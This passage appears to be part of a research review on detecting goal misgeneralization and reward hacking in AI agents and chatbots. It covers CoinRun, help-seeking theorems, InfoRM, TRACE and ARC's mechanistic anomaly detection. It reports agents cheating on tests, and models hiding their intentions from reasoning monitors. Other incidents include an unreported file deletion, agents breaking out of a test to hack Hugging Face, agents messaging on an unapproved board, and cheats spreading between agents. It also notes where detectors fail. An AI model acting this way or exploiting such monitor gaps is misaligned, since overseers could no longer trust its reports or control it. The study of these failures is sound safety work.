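Practical versions store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced method also edited stored levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it exact regret figures, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

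However, the best possible reward is not normally known exactly. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the same method had to estimate it from the agent's own attempts. The estimates were misleading, and the method did worse than ordinary training. When no distinguishing levels existed at the start, the method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

### Which goal the agent learns

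If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent ends up with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training under it may result in goal misgeneralization.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this. A system follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and training adjusts only these probabilities. Let *r*ᵢ be the average training reward of policy *i* and *r̄* the average over the whole mixture. If ηᵢ is the raw score that determines *w*ᵢ, training changes it at the rate

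*w*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually disappear. Policies that tie for the best reward all gain probability, but those that started with more gain it faster. If "go right" starts slightly more probable than "get the coin", its lead grows as long as any worse policy remains. Training a real network changes the policies as well as selecting among them, so this is at best a rough model of CoinRun.

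They also built a language model that behaves this way. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 transcripts in which two characters answer multiple-choice questions. Each question is labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On the same questions under label B, it fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

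As with the coding agent, whether a detector catches the failure depends on the reference set. Half of the fine-tuning transcripts contain that label, but none of the reinforcement-learning prompts do. A detector that used the prompts could probably catch the failure with a single feature for the label, but for one that used all the training data, both the label and the question would be familiar. Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure in deliberately and don't expect natural failures to resemble it closely. They present it as proof that a model that succeeds in training can fail elsewhere in a structured way.

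In another of their constructions, the labels are years. Training on questions labeled 2025 left the model underperforming on those labeled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't improve its performance on 2027. A developer who kept retraining the model on the latest data would see good results each year and the same failure the next.

It is hard to guess from the training data alone which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose colour over shape, going to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger set of maze experiments in which shape usually mattered more than colour. Its 108 agents were each trained to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then tested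 with 276 pairs of objects.

The agents behaved consistently when they met new pairs. The researchers scored every object for each agent, and in 89.73 percent of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. An agent with such consistent preferences may well act confidently in new situations, which would make its uncertainty a poor warning sign.

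After learning to pursue a second object, agents also tended to keep favouring features of the first, including features that played no part in the second task. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second object's other features. In that case, reversing the order of the tasks could change the final preferences considerably. A detector whose reference set covers only the last stage of training would therefore lack the data that explain some of the agent's behaviour.

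### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could notice the misplaced coin and ask for help. They trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the far end, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the altered levels. Whenever a novelty or uncertainty score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the next action.

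Five of the scores measured the agent's uncertainty about its own action, such as the probability of its most likely move or how evenly it spread probability over all moves. Using any of them to decide when to ask for help worked better than never asking, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

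The way the researchers set the thresholds reveals something else. A threshold that would flag 10 percent of steps on the training levels also led to requests on close to 10 percent of steps on the altered levels, and the same held for other percentages. So although the agent was failing on these levels, its uncertainty produced hardly more flags than normal. Even somebody who counted flags over thousands of steps would have had little sign of a change. (The comparison is not perfect, because the expert's moves also affected which situations came next.)

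#### No better than chance

The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, a detector that examines what the agent observes. It trains a network to map all reference examples close to a single point, then scores an input's novelty by its distance from that point. Deep SVDD only slightly outperformed the uncertainty scores when it used the raw picture, but did clearly better when it used the agent's activations in the layer before the output.

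An agent that asked the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did about as well as one that used Deep SVDD and significantly better than one that used the uncertainty scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The better version of Deep SVDD also asked throughout the level, but they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle.

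The fair comparison for any safeguard that asks for help is with random requests made at the same rate. Help from a competent expert improves results whenever it comes, so an improvement over no help is not evidence that the safeguard's detector recognised anything.

#### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the altered levels, using the reward. This would normally be cheating, since developers seldom have the deployment situations in advance. One rule took the raw picture as input, and the other took the agent's activations.

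| Input to the rule | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both rules far outperformed every other method, including the expert playing alone. The rule that used the raw picture triggered requests for the expert's help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The rule that used the agent's activations triggered them near ledges, where coins often were, so the expert decided how to jump. If the coin were present in half of all steps, only about 31 percent of the second rule's requests would occur while it was present.

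The obvious explanation is that the agent's activations did not represent the coin. During training, the agent could get every reward by going right and avoiding obstacles, so it did not need to distinguish a coin from the background. A novelty detector that uses those activations would then be unable to detect the coin, just as it could not detect a siren that was absent from the car's inputs. In CoinRun, however, the coin was visible in the input image, and the agent's training failed to preserve that information.

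The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers examined only one layer, and a rule can fail to use information that is present, particularly when ledges already provide a good strategy. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to report the coin's position from each layer. The requests at the far wall are also open to interpretation. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may in some sense have registered that no coin was there. It may equally have been uncertain because training levels ended at that point and it had no experience of what comes next.

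If the explanation is right, detection based on an agent's own features is limited, because the features that would expose a misgeneralized goal may be missing in exactly the agents that have one. An agent that had trained with some coins in other places would probably represent the coin, but it would also be much more likely to pursue it. A separate detector with broader training could avoid this problem, since the raw picture does contain the coin. It would still need some basis for treating the position of one small coin as more important than the many backgrounds, platforms and monsters that also differ from level to level.

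#### A rule based on time

A follow-up led by Pavel Czempin, whose collaborators included Trinh and Plaut, covered both CoinRun and a maze game. Plaut reports that sophisticated novelty detectors were again ineffective, and that they did worse than a much simpler rule under which the agent asks for help if it has worked on a level for a while without solving it.

This rule does use a kind of novelty. A competent agent finished most training levels quickly, so a long attempt is unusual even if every picture in it looks ordinary. But the rule responds to any lack of progress, whether the cause is a wrong goal or a difficult level, and only after the agent has had time to go wrong. The delay is often acceptable in CoinRun because the expert can take the agent back to the coin. The rule would be much less useful if the first mistake were irreversible, or if pursuing the wrong goal finished the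 task on time.

### A theorem about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove a mathematical guarantee for irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent faces *T* situations in succession. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

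They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the mentor's overall chance and the agent's shrinks to zero as *T* grows, as does the share of situations in which the agent asks. The agent thus becomes nearly as safe as the mentor while needing less and less help.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor for help at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to propose an action. The second part finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is farther from the current one than a set threshold, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

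In the proof, random questions limit how often the agent proposes the wrong action, and the distance check limits how bad each wrong action can be. Random asking, the baseline that was hard to beat in CoinRun, is therefore also part of the algorithm.

The first part assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues show that without this restriction, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of situations is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the right action in each independently, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough time a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

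#### Advice from similar situations

The distance check relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. Let π(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and let μ(*x*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe there. For some constant *L* and any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Following advice meant for a similar situation is almost as safe as following the right advice, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

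CoinRun shows how this can fail. Take two frames that are identical except that the second has a coin just behind the agent. The expert goes right in the first and turns back in the second. If the frames are 0.01 apart in pixels, on a scale where typical frames are 1 apart, and going right in the second frame loses everything, then *L* must be at least 100.

Since *L* is finite, the theorem still applies, but it guarantees very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward, and sets the threshold at *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With 10 dimensions and a million steps, the threshold is about 0.28. The theorem limits the loss from one mistake to *L* times the threshold, or about 28, which is useless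 because the loss can never exceed 1. The threshold would take 10²² steps to fall to 0.01, so in practice the distance check would never detect the coin.

The 2025 paper defends the assumption with a medical example. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre one probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, the two spots would be very different under a good description of the situation, and local generalization would hold for that description. The agent only needs a way to find out how far a new situation is from earlier ones, not the description.

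It is a fair reply to the objection that the assumption is false, but it makes the assumption almost too easy to satisfy. Suppose the description of each situation includes the mentor's correct action as an extra coordinate, so that situations with different right actions are at least 1 apart. Local generalization then always holds with *L* = 1, but an agent that could measure those distances would already know what to do. The hard part is to find a measure of distance that an agent can compute without knowing the answer and that still separates situations requiring different actions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their requirement to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they describe as a major open problem.

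They also point out that the guarantee improves very slowly when situations have many dimensions. Leaving aside constants, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is at most *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* the number of dimensions. After a million steps, this limit is about 3 percent for one dimension, 53 percent for 10 and 93 percent for 100. To halve it in 10 dimensions, the agent would have to run about 4 million times as long. These are upper limits, so an agent might ask much less often, and starting with recorded advice could lower them considerably.

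The theorem also assumes that the agent follows the algorithm, so it doesn't cover deliberate misbehaviour once supervision ends. Even if the agent does follow it, the guarantee depends on the features used to measure distance. In CoinRun those features would have to include the coin, which the trained agent's own activations apparently didn't encode.

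## Reward hacking: which exploits look unfamiliar

In CoinRun, every reward in training was accurate. When the reward is wrong, a novelty detector's chance of detecting the resulting failure depends largely on where the reward is wrong.

Some rewards are wrong in situations that come up constantly in training. If a coding agent can edit the tests that determine its reward, nearly every programming task offers a chance to cheat. Training reinforces cheating whenever the agent tries it, which produces a *learned exploit*. By the time developers deploy the agent, it has cheated many times in training, so both the task and the agent's response to it are familiar.

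Other rewards are right in ordinary situations and wrong elsewhere. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. It is fairly reliable for answers similar to those people compared, but reinforcement learning can push the chatbot's answers beyond that range, as in extremal Goodhart. With this *reward-model drift*, the hacked answers are unfamiliar compared with the reward model's training data, so a detector has a much better chance of catching them.

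Drift can also turn into a learned exploit if training continues until the drifted answers fill the recent training data.

### Learned exploits in coding agents

Developers like to use tests as rewards because tests run automatically and their results seem objective. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that such a reward checks only the final result, not how the model reached it. A real solution and a trick that passes the tests therefore earn the same reward, even on ordinary tasks.

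The survey also describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read coding models' reasoning to catch reward hacking. When training used the monitor's verdicts, models could learn to leave their intentions out of their reasoning while still exploiting the environment.

Tests of finished models show how often agents still cheat after training. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the same test of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8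 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. They are also only indirect evidence about training, because a low rate can mean either that training never rewarded cheating or that developers later trained it away.

Some of this cheating would look routine to a detector. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file and finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting a large file is a normal way to free up space, and this deletion was wrong only because another team was still using the file.

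Other exploits are easy to notice. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Faisal adds that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. This behaviour would look unusual compared with almost any reference set, and a simple rule about network traffic could also catch it.

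#### Cheating by ordinary means

The UK's AI Security Institute measured cheating in tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, and that the rates for four other models ranged from 7.8 to 12.6 percent. The models' methods included searching the internet for existing solutions and probing the test software for leaked answers. Agents routinely search the internet, so a search is a useful warning sign only if the detector also takes the task's rules into account.

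AISI used a language model to review the runs and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of past evaluations, which found agents solving tasks with information they were not supposed to have. NIST staff confirmed every successful case of cheating the agency reports, but they could not confirm cases the review tool had overlooked.

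*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting exploits in coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The resulting labels are much better, but they cover only exploits that someone thought to plant.

#### Exploits that spread after training

An exploit can become common without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

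Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When given an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record earlier. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

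Comparing each agent with its teammates would therefore be a poor way to look for anomalies. The first cheat in a network might stand out, but once it had spread through a team, an honest agent would look unusual.

#### When cheating is too common to be unusual

A detector can't catch more failures than it raises flags, which limits recall on learned exploits just as it does on the rare distinguishing levels in training. If a detector flags the most unusual 1 percent of a model's own runs, its recall can't exceed 2 percent when the model cheats in half of them. When the model cheats in 0.8 percent of them, the detector could in principle catch every case.

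Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates in everyday work may be quite different. But a detector that uses a model's own behaviour as its reference set is least likely to catch exploits in the models that cheat most, so those models need a reference set from another source.

### Comparing a policy with one that people trust

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test of detectors against an outside standard. They trained agents of different sizes on nine proxy rewards, each different from the true reward in a known way, in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got a lower true reward. With four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once they passed a certain size.

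These are mostly learned exploits. The researchers wrote the proxies as formulas, which were wrong on the same roads and epidemics in which the agents trained. In most cases the proxy was strongly correlated with the true reward, so comparing the two on typical behaviour would have been reassuring.

#### What the hacking policies did

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The aim was to keep travel times short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which raised the average because the many cars on the highway kept up their speed.

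A single moment of this looks normal, because a car that is waiting for a gap also stands still beside moving traffic. For each of its cars, the agent received the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly in front and behind. This input didn't include how long the car had waited, so a detector that used one input at a time would have had little information to distinguish the exploit from normal waiting. A detector that used several minutes of data could have detected that the car never moved, much as the time-based rule worked in CoinRun.

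The COVID agent could tighten, relax or maintain social-distancing rules. The true reward covered public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. Larger agents tightened the rules earlier than small ones, when few people were in intensive care. This kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average, so many people would call it good policy, and it counted as a failure only because of its political cost. Strict rules and nearly empty hospitals are each familiar, but the combination is unusual compared with a government that waits for visible signs of an outbreak.

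In Riverraid, some agents that earned reward for surviving without shooting found a bug that kept their plane at the start of the level. Every game passes through that position, so again the unusual part was how long the plane stayed there.

#### Measuring distance between policies

For each task, Pan and colleagues chose a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized agent that people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector let the unknown agent act and regularly stopped to compare the two. At each stop it asked how likely each agent was to take each action in the situation that the unknown agent had reached. One measure of the difference was the Hellinger distance,

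*H* = ½ Σ (√*P*(*a*) − √*Q*(*a*))²

where *P*(*a*) and *Q*(*a*) are the probabilities that the two agents give to action *a*. It is 0 when the agents behave identically and 1 when they never choose the same action. If one agent tightens the rules with probability 0.9 and maintains them with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each agent's probabilities with the average of the two.

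This procedure checks whether the trusted agent would have acted differently in the same situation, rather than whether the situation is familiar, so it can flag a strange response to an ordinary situation. It may be less informative in situations the trusted agent has never encountered, because that agent's own choices there could be arbitrary.

The detector scored each run by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of its distances. Pan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well these scores separated problematic policies from acceptable ones.

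| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic and acceptable policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: goals weighted wrongly | 7 and 3 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging: speed measured only near the ramp | 9 and 7 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging: speed in place of travel time | 7 and 16 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck: goals weighted wrongly | 9 and 3 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
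| COVID: political cost left out | 6 and 7 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

The mean Jensen–Shannon score did well on the highway bottleneck task but slightly worse than chance on the COVID task, where the range of Hellinger distances gave an AUROC of 0.881. On the task where cars stopped on the ramp, both mean scores were close to chance. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task.

How the distances are combined may explain the COVID result. Suppose a hacking agent exactly matches the trusted agent on 195 of 200 days but differs by 0.4 on the five days when it tightens the rules early. Its mean distance is 0.01 and its range is 0.4. A harmless agent that differs by 0.02 to 0.04 every day might have a mean of 0.03 and a range of 0.02. The hacking agent would therefore look more suspicious than the harmless one by range, but not by mean. Which measure works better depends on whether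 the exploit is concentrated in a few decisions, which developers usually don't know in advance.

These scores are based on very few policies. An AUROC of 0.889 on the bottleneck task means that the detector ordered 24 of 27 pairs correctly, and only three of the policies were acceptable. On COVID, the two extreme results correspond to 19 and 37 of 42 pairs. One of the researchers also labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. The experiment shows that a trusted policy can expose some learned exploits, but a developer couldn't rely on any one of these scores for a new task.

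Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could include a detector in the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that the agent would then optimise against the detector, so the detector would have to withstand a search for its mistakes.

### Hacked answers as outliers

The best evidence for novelty detection comes from chatbots trained against a reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called InfoRM and found that reward-hacked answers stood out clearly in its internal representation. They tested this with four language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and with fifteen sets of prompts.

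#### How InfoRM represents answers

An ordinary reward model can pick up anything that correlates with people's preferences in its training data, such as length. InfoRM first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and then computes the reward from those numbers alone. Training tries to maximise

*I*(*S*; *Y*) − β · *I*(*X*; *S* | *Y*)

Here *X* is the text, *S* its latent representation and *Y* people's choice between two answers. *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts people's choices. The second penalises any other information the representation retains about the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Miao and colleagues can't compute these quantities directly, so they optimise an approximation that also pulls the representations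 towards a standard bell curve.

#### How the detector works

The reference answers are the ones the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer's latent representation from the mean of the reference answers. If the reference answers follow a bell curve in every direction, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. The detector can therefore calculate a *p*-value, the probability that a reference answer would be at least as far from the mean as the new one.

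The detector flags an answer if its *p*-value is below a cut-off such as 0.01. At that cut-off, it flags answers with a squared distance above 9.2 if each answer is represented by two numbers, or above 23.2 if each is represented by ten. The share of flagged answers serves as a measure of how severe the hacking is.

A cut-off of 0.01 should give a false positive rate of 1 percent, but the actual rate depends on how well the bell curve fits. Miao and colleagues improve the fit by discarding reference answers that lie too far out. This makes the reference cloud tighter, so the detector may well flag more than 1 percent of all the original answers. Treating 0.01 as a setting to adjust is safer than treating it as a measured error rate.

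During reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and later rose sharply. The answers also got worse late in training, according to GPT-4, which compared them with answers from before reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore use the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop training, even if they didn't trust the flag on any single answer.

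#### Why the representation matters

The result did not carry over to the internal representation of a standard reward model, where answers were more scattered and outliers were not reliably hacked answers. It also depended on the distance measure. In one language model, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from normal ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily under straight-line distance. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two representations, was close to zero for nearly every answer.

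A detector can catch reward-model drift only if the drifted answers differ from earlier ones in the features that the detector uses. InfoRM may have an advantage in detecting hacks such as needless refusals. A refusal is ordinary text, and it is odd only as a reply to a harmless question. A reward model that learns which replies suit which questions may encode the relation between the two.

The compression could also hide some hacks. If the people who compared answers seldom checked whether a quoted source existed, InfoRM may have left that information out, much as the CoinRun agent's activations apparently left out the coin. An answer with an invented source could then fall in the middle of the reference cloud.

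#### Which hacks the labels cover

Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers. They gave it guidelines based on hacks that researchers had already described: excessive caution, replies that miss the point, and long-winded or repetitive text. GPT-4 could label thousands of answers, and they cite evidence that its judgments agree well with people's.

But the guidelines cover hacks that a reader can recognise from the text, and these are probably also the most likely to look unusual. Suppose there are 60 obvious hacks and 40 subtle ones, and the detector flags 57 of the obvious hacks and 8 of the subtle ones. If GPT-4 labels only the obvious hacks, the detector's recall appears to be 95 percent, although its true recall is 65 percent. The 8 subtle hacks it caught would count as false alarms.

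The numbers in this example are invented, and the real gap could be smaller or larger. The experiments support the claim that familiar kinds of chatbot hacks become outliers in a suitable representation. They provide much less evidence about whether a persuasive wrong answer that GPT-4 would also accept becomes an outlier.

#### Penalising outliers in training

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty, so that the language model maximised

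reward − γ · distance

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the situation that Pan and colleagues warned about, since training now favours answers that the detector accepts. The results were nevertheless good. On prompts that tested harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama model trained with the penalty in 39.2 percent of comparisons and those of a model trained without it in 16.3 percent, with ties in the rest. The penalty also improved on the usual penalty for divergence from the base policy in most comparisons, perhaps because it let the model change its wording as long as the latent representation stayed close to the reference answers.

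GPT-4 judged the text without using InfoRM's representation, so the improvement is evidence that such a penalty does more than teach a model to evade the detector. Subtle hacks could still fool both GPT-4 and the detector. After training with the penalty, a low share of flagged answers is also weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Teaching the reward model about exploits

Another response to drift is to search for bad answers that score highly and use them as training examples. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a method of this general kind. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, by Beigi and colleagues, a second network, the auditor, uses the reward model's internal representation to learn to separate exploits from answers that people would prefer. It can then identify an undeserved high score even if the score looks normal.

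An auditor of this kind learns what exploits look like from correctly labeled examples, so it doesn't need them to be unusual. Its developers therefore depend on the search that supplies the examples. The Go experiments are a reason for some caution, because defended versions of KataGo still lost many games to new attackers.

A reward model can learn to reject an exploit if its training data includes that exploit with a low score. Adding the exploit to a novelty detector's training data would instead lead the detector to accept it, as with the loops in Go, because the detector is trained without labels.

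Evaluator Stress Tests, another method in the survey, test the reward model itself for the weakness. They alter an answer's formatting or damage its content and compare how much the score changes. If formatting affects the score more than content does, recent gains in reward may not reflect better answers. The method can detect this even when every answer looks ordinary, but only if someone already suspects formatting. Disagreement among several reward models is another possible warning sign.

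### Judging one run or several

Language models can also read an agent's run and judge whether it contains a hack. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether models do this better when they see other runs for comparison. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding runs. Of these, 249 are harmless, and the rest contain at least one of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs and was told to make the hacks realistic and hard to spot. Three software engineers then checked the runs and rejected about a fifth.

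GPT-5.2 was the best of the tested models, with a detection rate of 45 percent on single runs and 63 percent on groups of runs. Seeing more runs at once seems to help models detect what is odd about one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no harmless runs when it judged them singly, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score improved even more than GPT-5.2's, rising by 34 percentage points when it was given ten runs together.

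#### What the detection rate measures

The introduction to TRACE describes 63 percent as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 found, but the paper defines the detection rate as a macro F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for hacked runs and the F1 score for harmless ones. A detector that called all 517 runs harmless would have an F1 of 0 for hacks and about 65 percent for harmless runs, so its macro F1 would be about 33 percent. By that standard, 45 percent is weak.

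The mix of runs also affects the score. If 90 percent of the runs were harmless, the same useless detector would score about 47 percent. Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of harmless runs in their groups between 25 and 90 percent, so the mix could explain some of the improvement from 45 to 63 percent. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models also became much better at naming the type of hack when they saw five runs instead of one, with smaller gains at ten.

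#### Good company helps

The models did better when most of the other runs in a group were harmless and worse when most contained hacks. This is the reference set problem again. During training, developers often generate several attempts at the same task and compare them. Early on, a single attempt that edits the tests would stand out among legitimate ones, but if the exploit has already spread to most attempts, the comparison helps much less.

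The models were fairly good at identifying tampering with tests, which leaves visible traces in the code. They did much worse on hacks that depend on the purpose of the task, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had openly mentioned the shortcut.

TRACE tests more than novelty detection, because a language model can use prior knowledge of what test editing means and why it is wrong. A detector that measured only distance from a reference set would lack that knowledge. The runs are also synthetic, and hacks a model writes on request may differ from those that emerge in training.

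### The argument against simple anomaly detection

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that classical anomaly detection, which enforces fixed rules or counts how often a system visits certain states, is "inherently insufficient" for modern language models. They say reward hacking used to show in surface features of a model's behaviour, such as excessive length, but models increasingly adapt to how people evaluate them. A model that has learned which signs a monitor looks for can avoid them and still exploit the reward. The survey recommends studying the meaning of outputs and the model's internal states.

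The survey argues this without measuring how many hacks simple methods miss. "Inherently" is probably too strong, since a simple rule could have caught agents leaving a sealed test environment. Several methods the survey recommends are also forms of anomaly detection. For instance, Miao and colleagues' detector uses a distance measure from 1936 and succeeds because of a better representation.

The survey's account of reward hacking understates the argument for learned exploits. Wang and colleagues often describe hacking as a move into regions where the reward model had little data, which is drift. But an agent that edits a test can earn an undeserved reward without visiting unusual states. Counting states would miss this even if the agent knew nothing about its monitors and didn't try to hide.

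## Checking how an output was produced instead of how the input looks

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that detectors should look for novelty inside the model. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", means getting a model to report what it knows.) In ARC's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owners want to use these predictions to choose plans that keep the diamond safe. But some plans lead to *sensor tampering*, in which somebody steals the diamond and keeps the cameras showing it.

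Good enough tampering produces images identical to those of a safe diamond, so a detector that uses only the images must give both cases the same score. A planner that searches for such images will choose tampering whenever that is easier than stopping a thief.

The model probably reaches the two predictions differently, representing a diamond that stays where it is in one case and a fake diamond or a doctored camera in the other. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags an output that a model reached by an unusual internal process, even if the input looks ordinary. It does not flag a strange input that the model processes normally.

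### Explaining the normal case

The owners start by collecting trusted examples, in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure it is really there. Next they need an explanation of how the network's weights turn these inputs into predictions of a diamond. The explanation has to describe the computation, so it isn't enough to say that training rewarded accurate predictions. For example, the explanation might be that the model tracks a stable arrangement of atoms and computes how light reflects off it. Finally, when the model predicts a diamond for a new input, the detector tests whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.

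Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation for the unchanged picture fails. ARC argues that it would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to reproduce the same arrangement.

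A real explanation would have many parts, and tampering may have some small probability even in carefully chosen training data. ARC therefore proposes a cautious rule in which the owners pick a number ε larger than the total probability of all bad reasons. They consider every subset of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data, and accept a new prediction only if each of these subsets explains it.

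Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diamond appears on camera for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A lock stops the thief | 4.9% |
| A guard dog stops the thief | 0.05% |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.05% |

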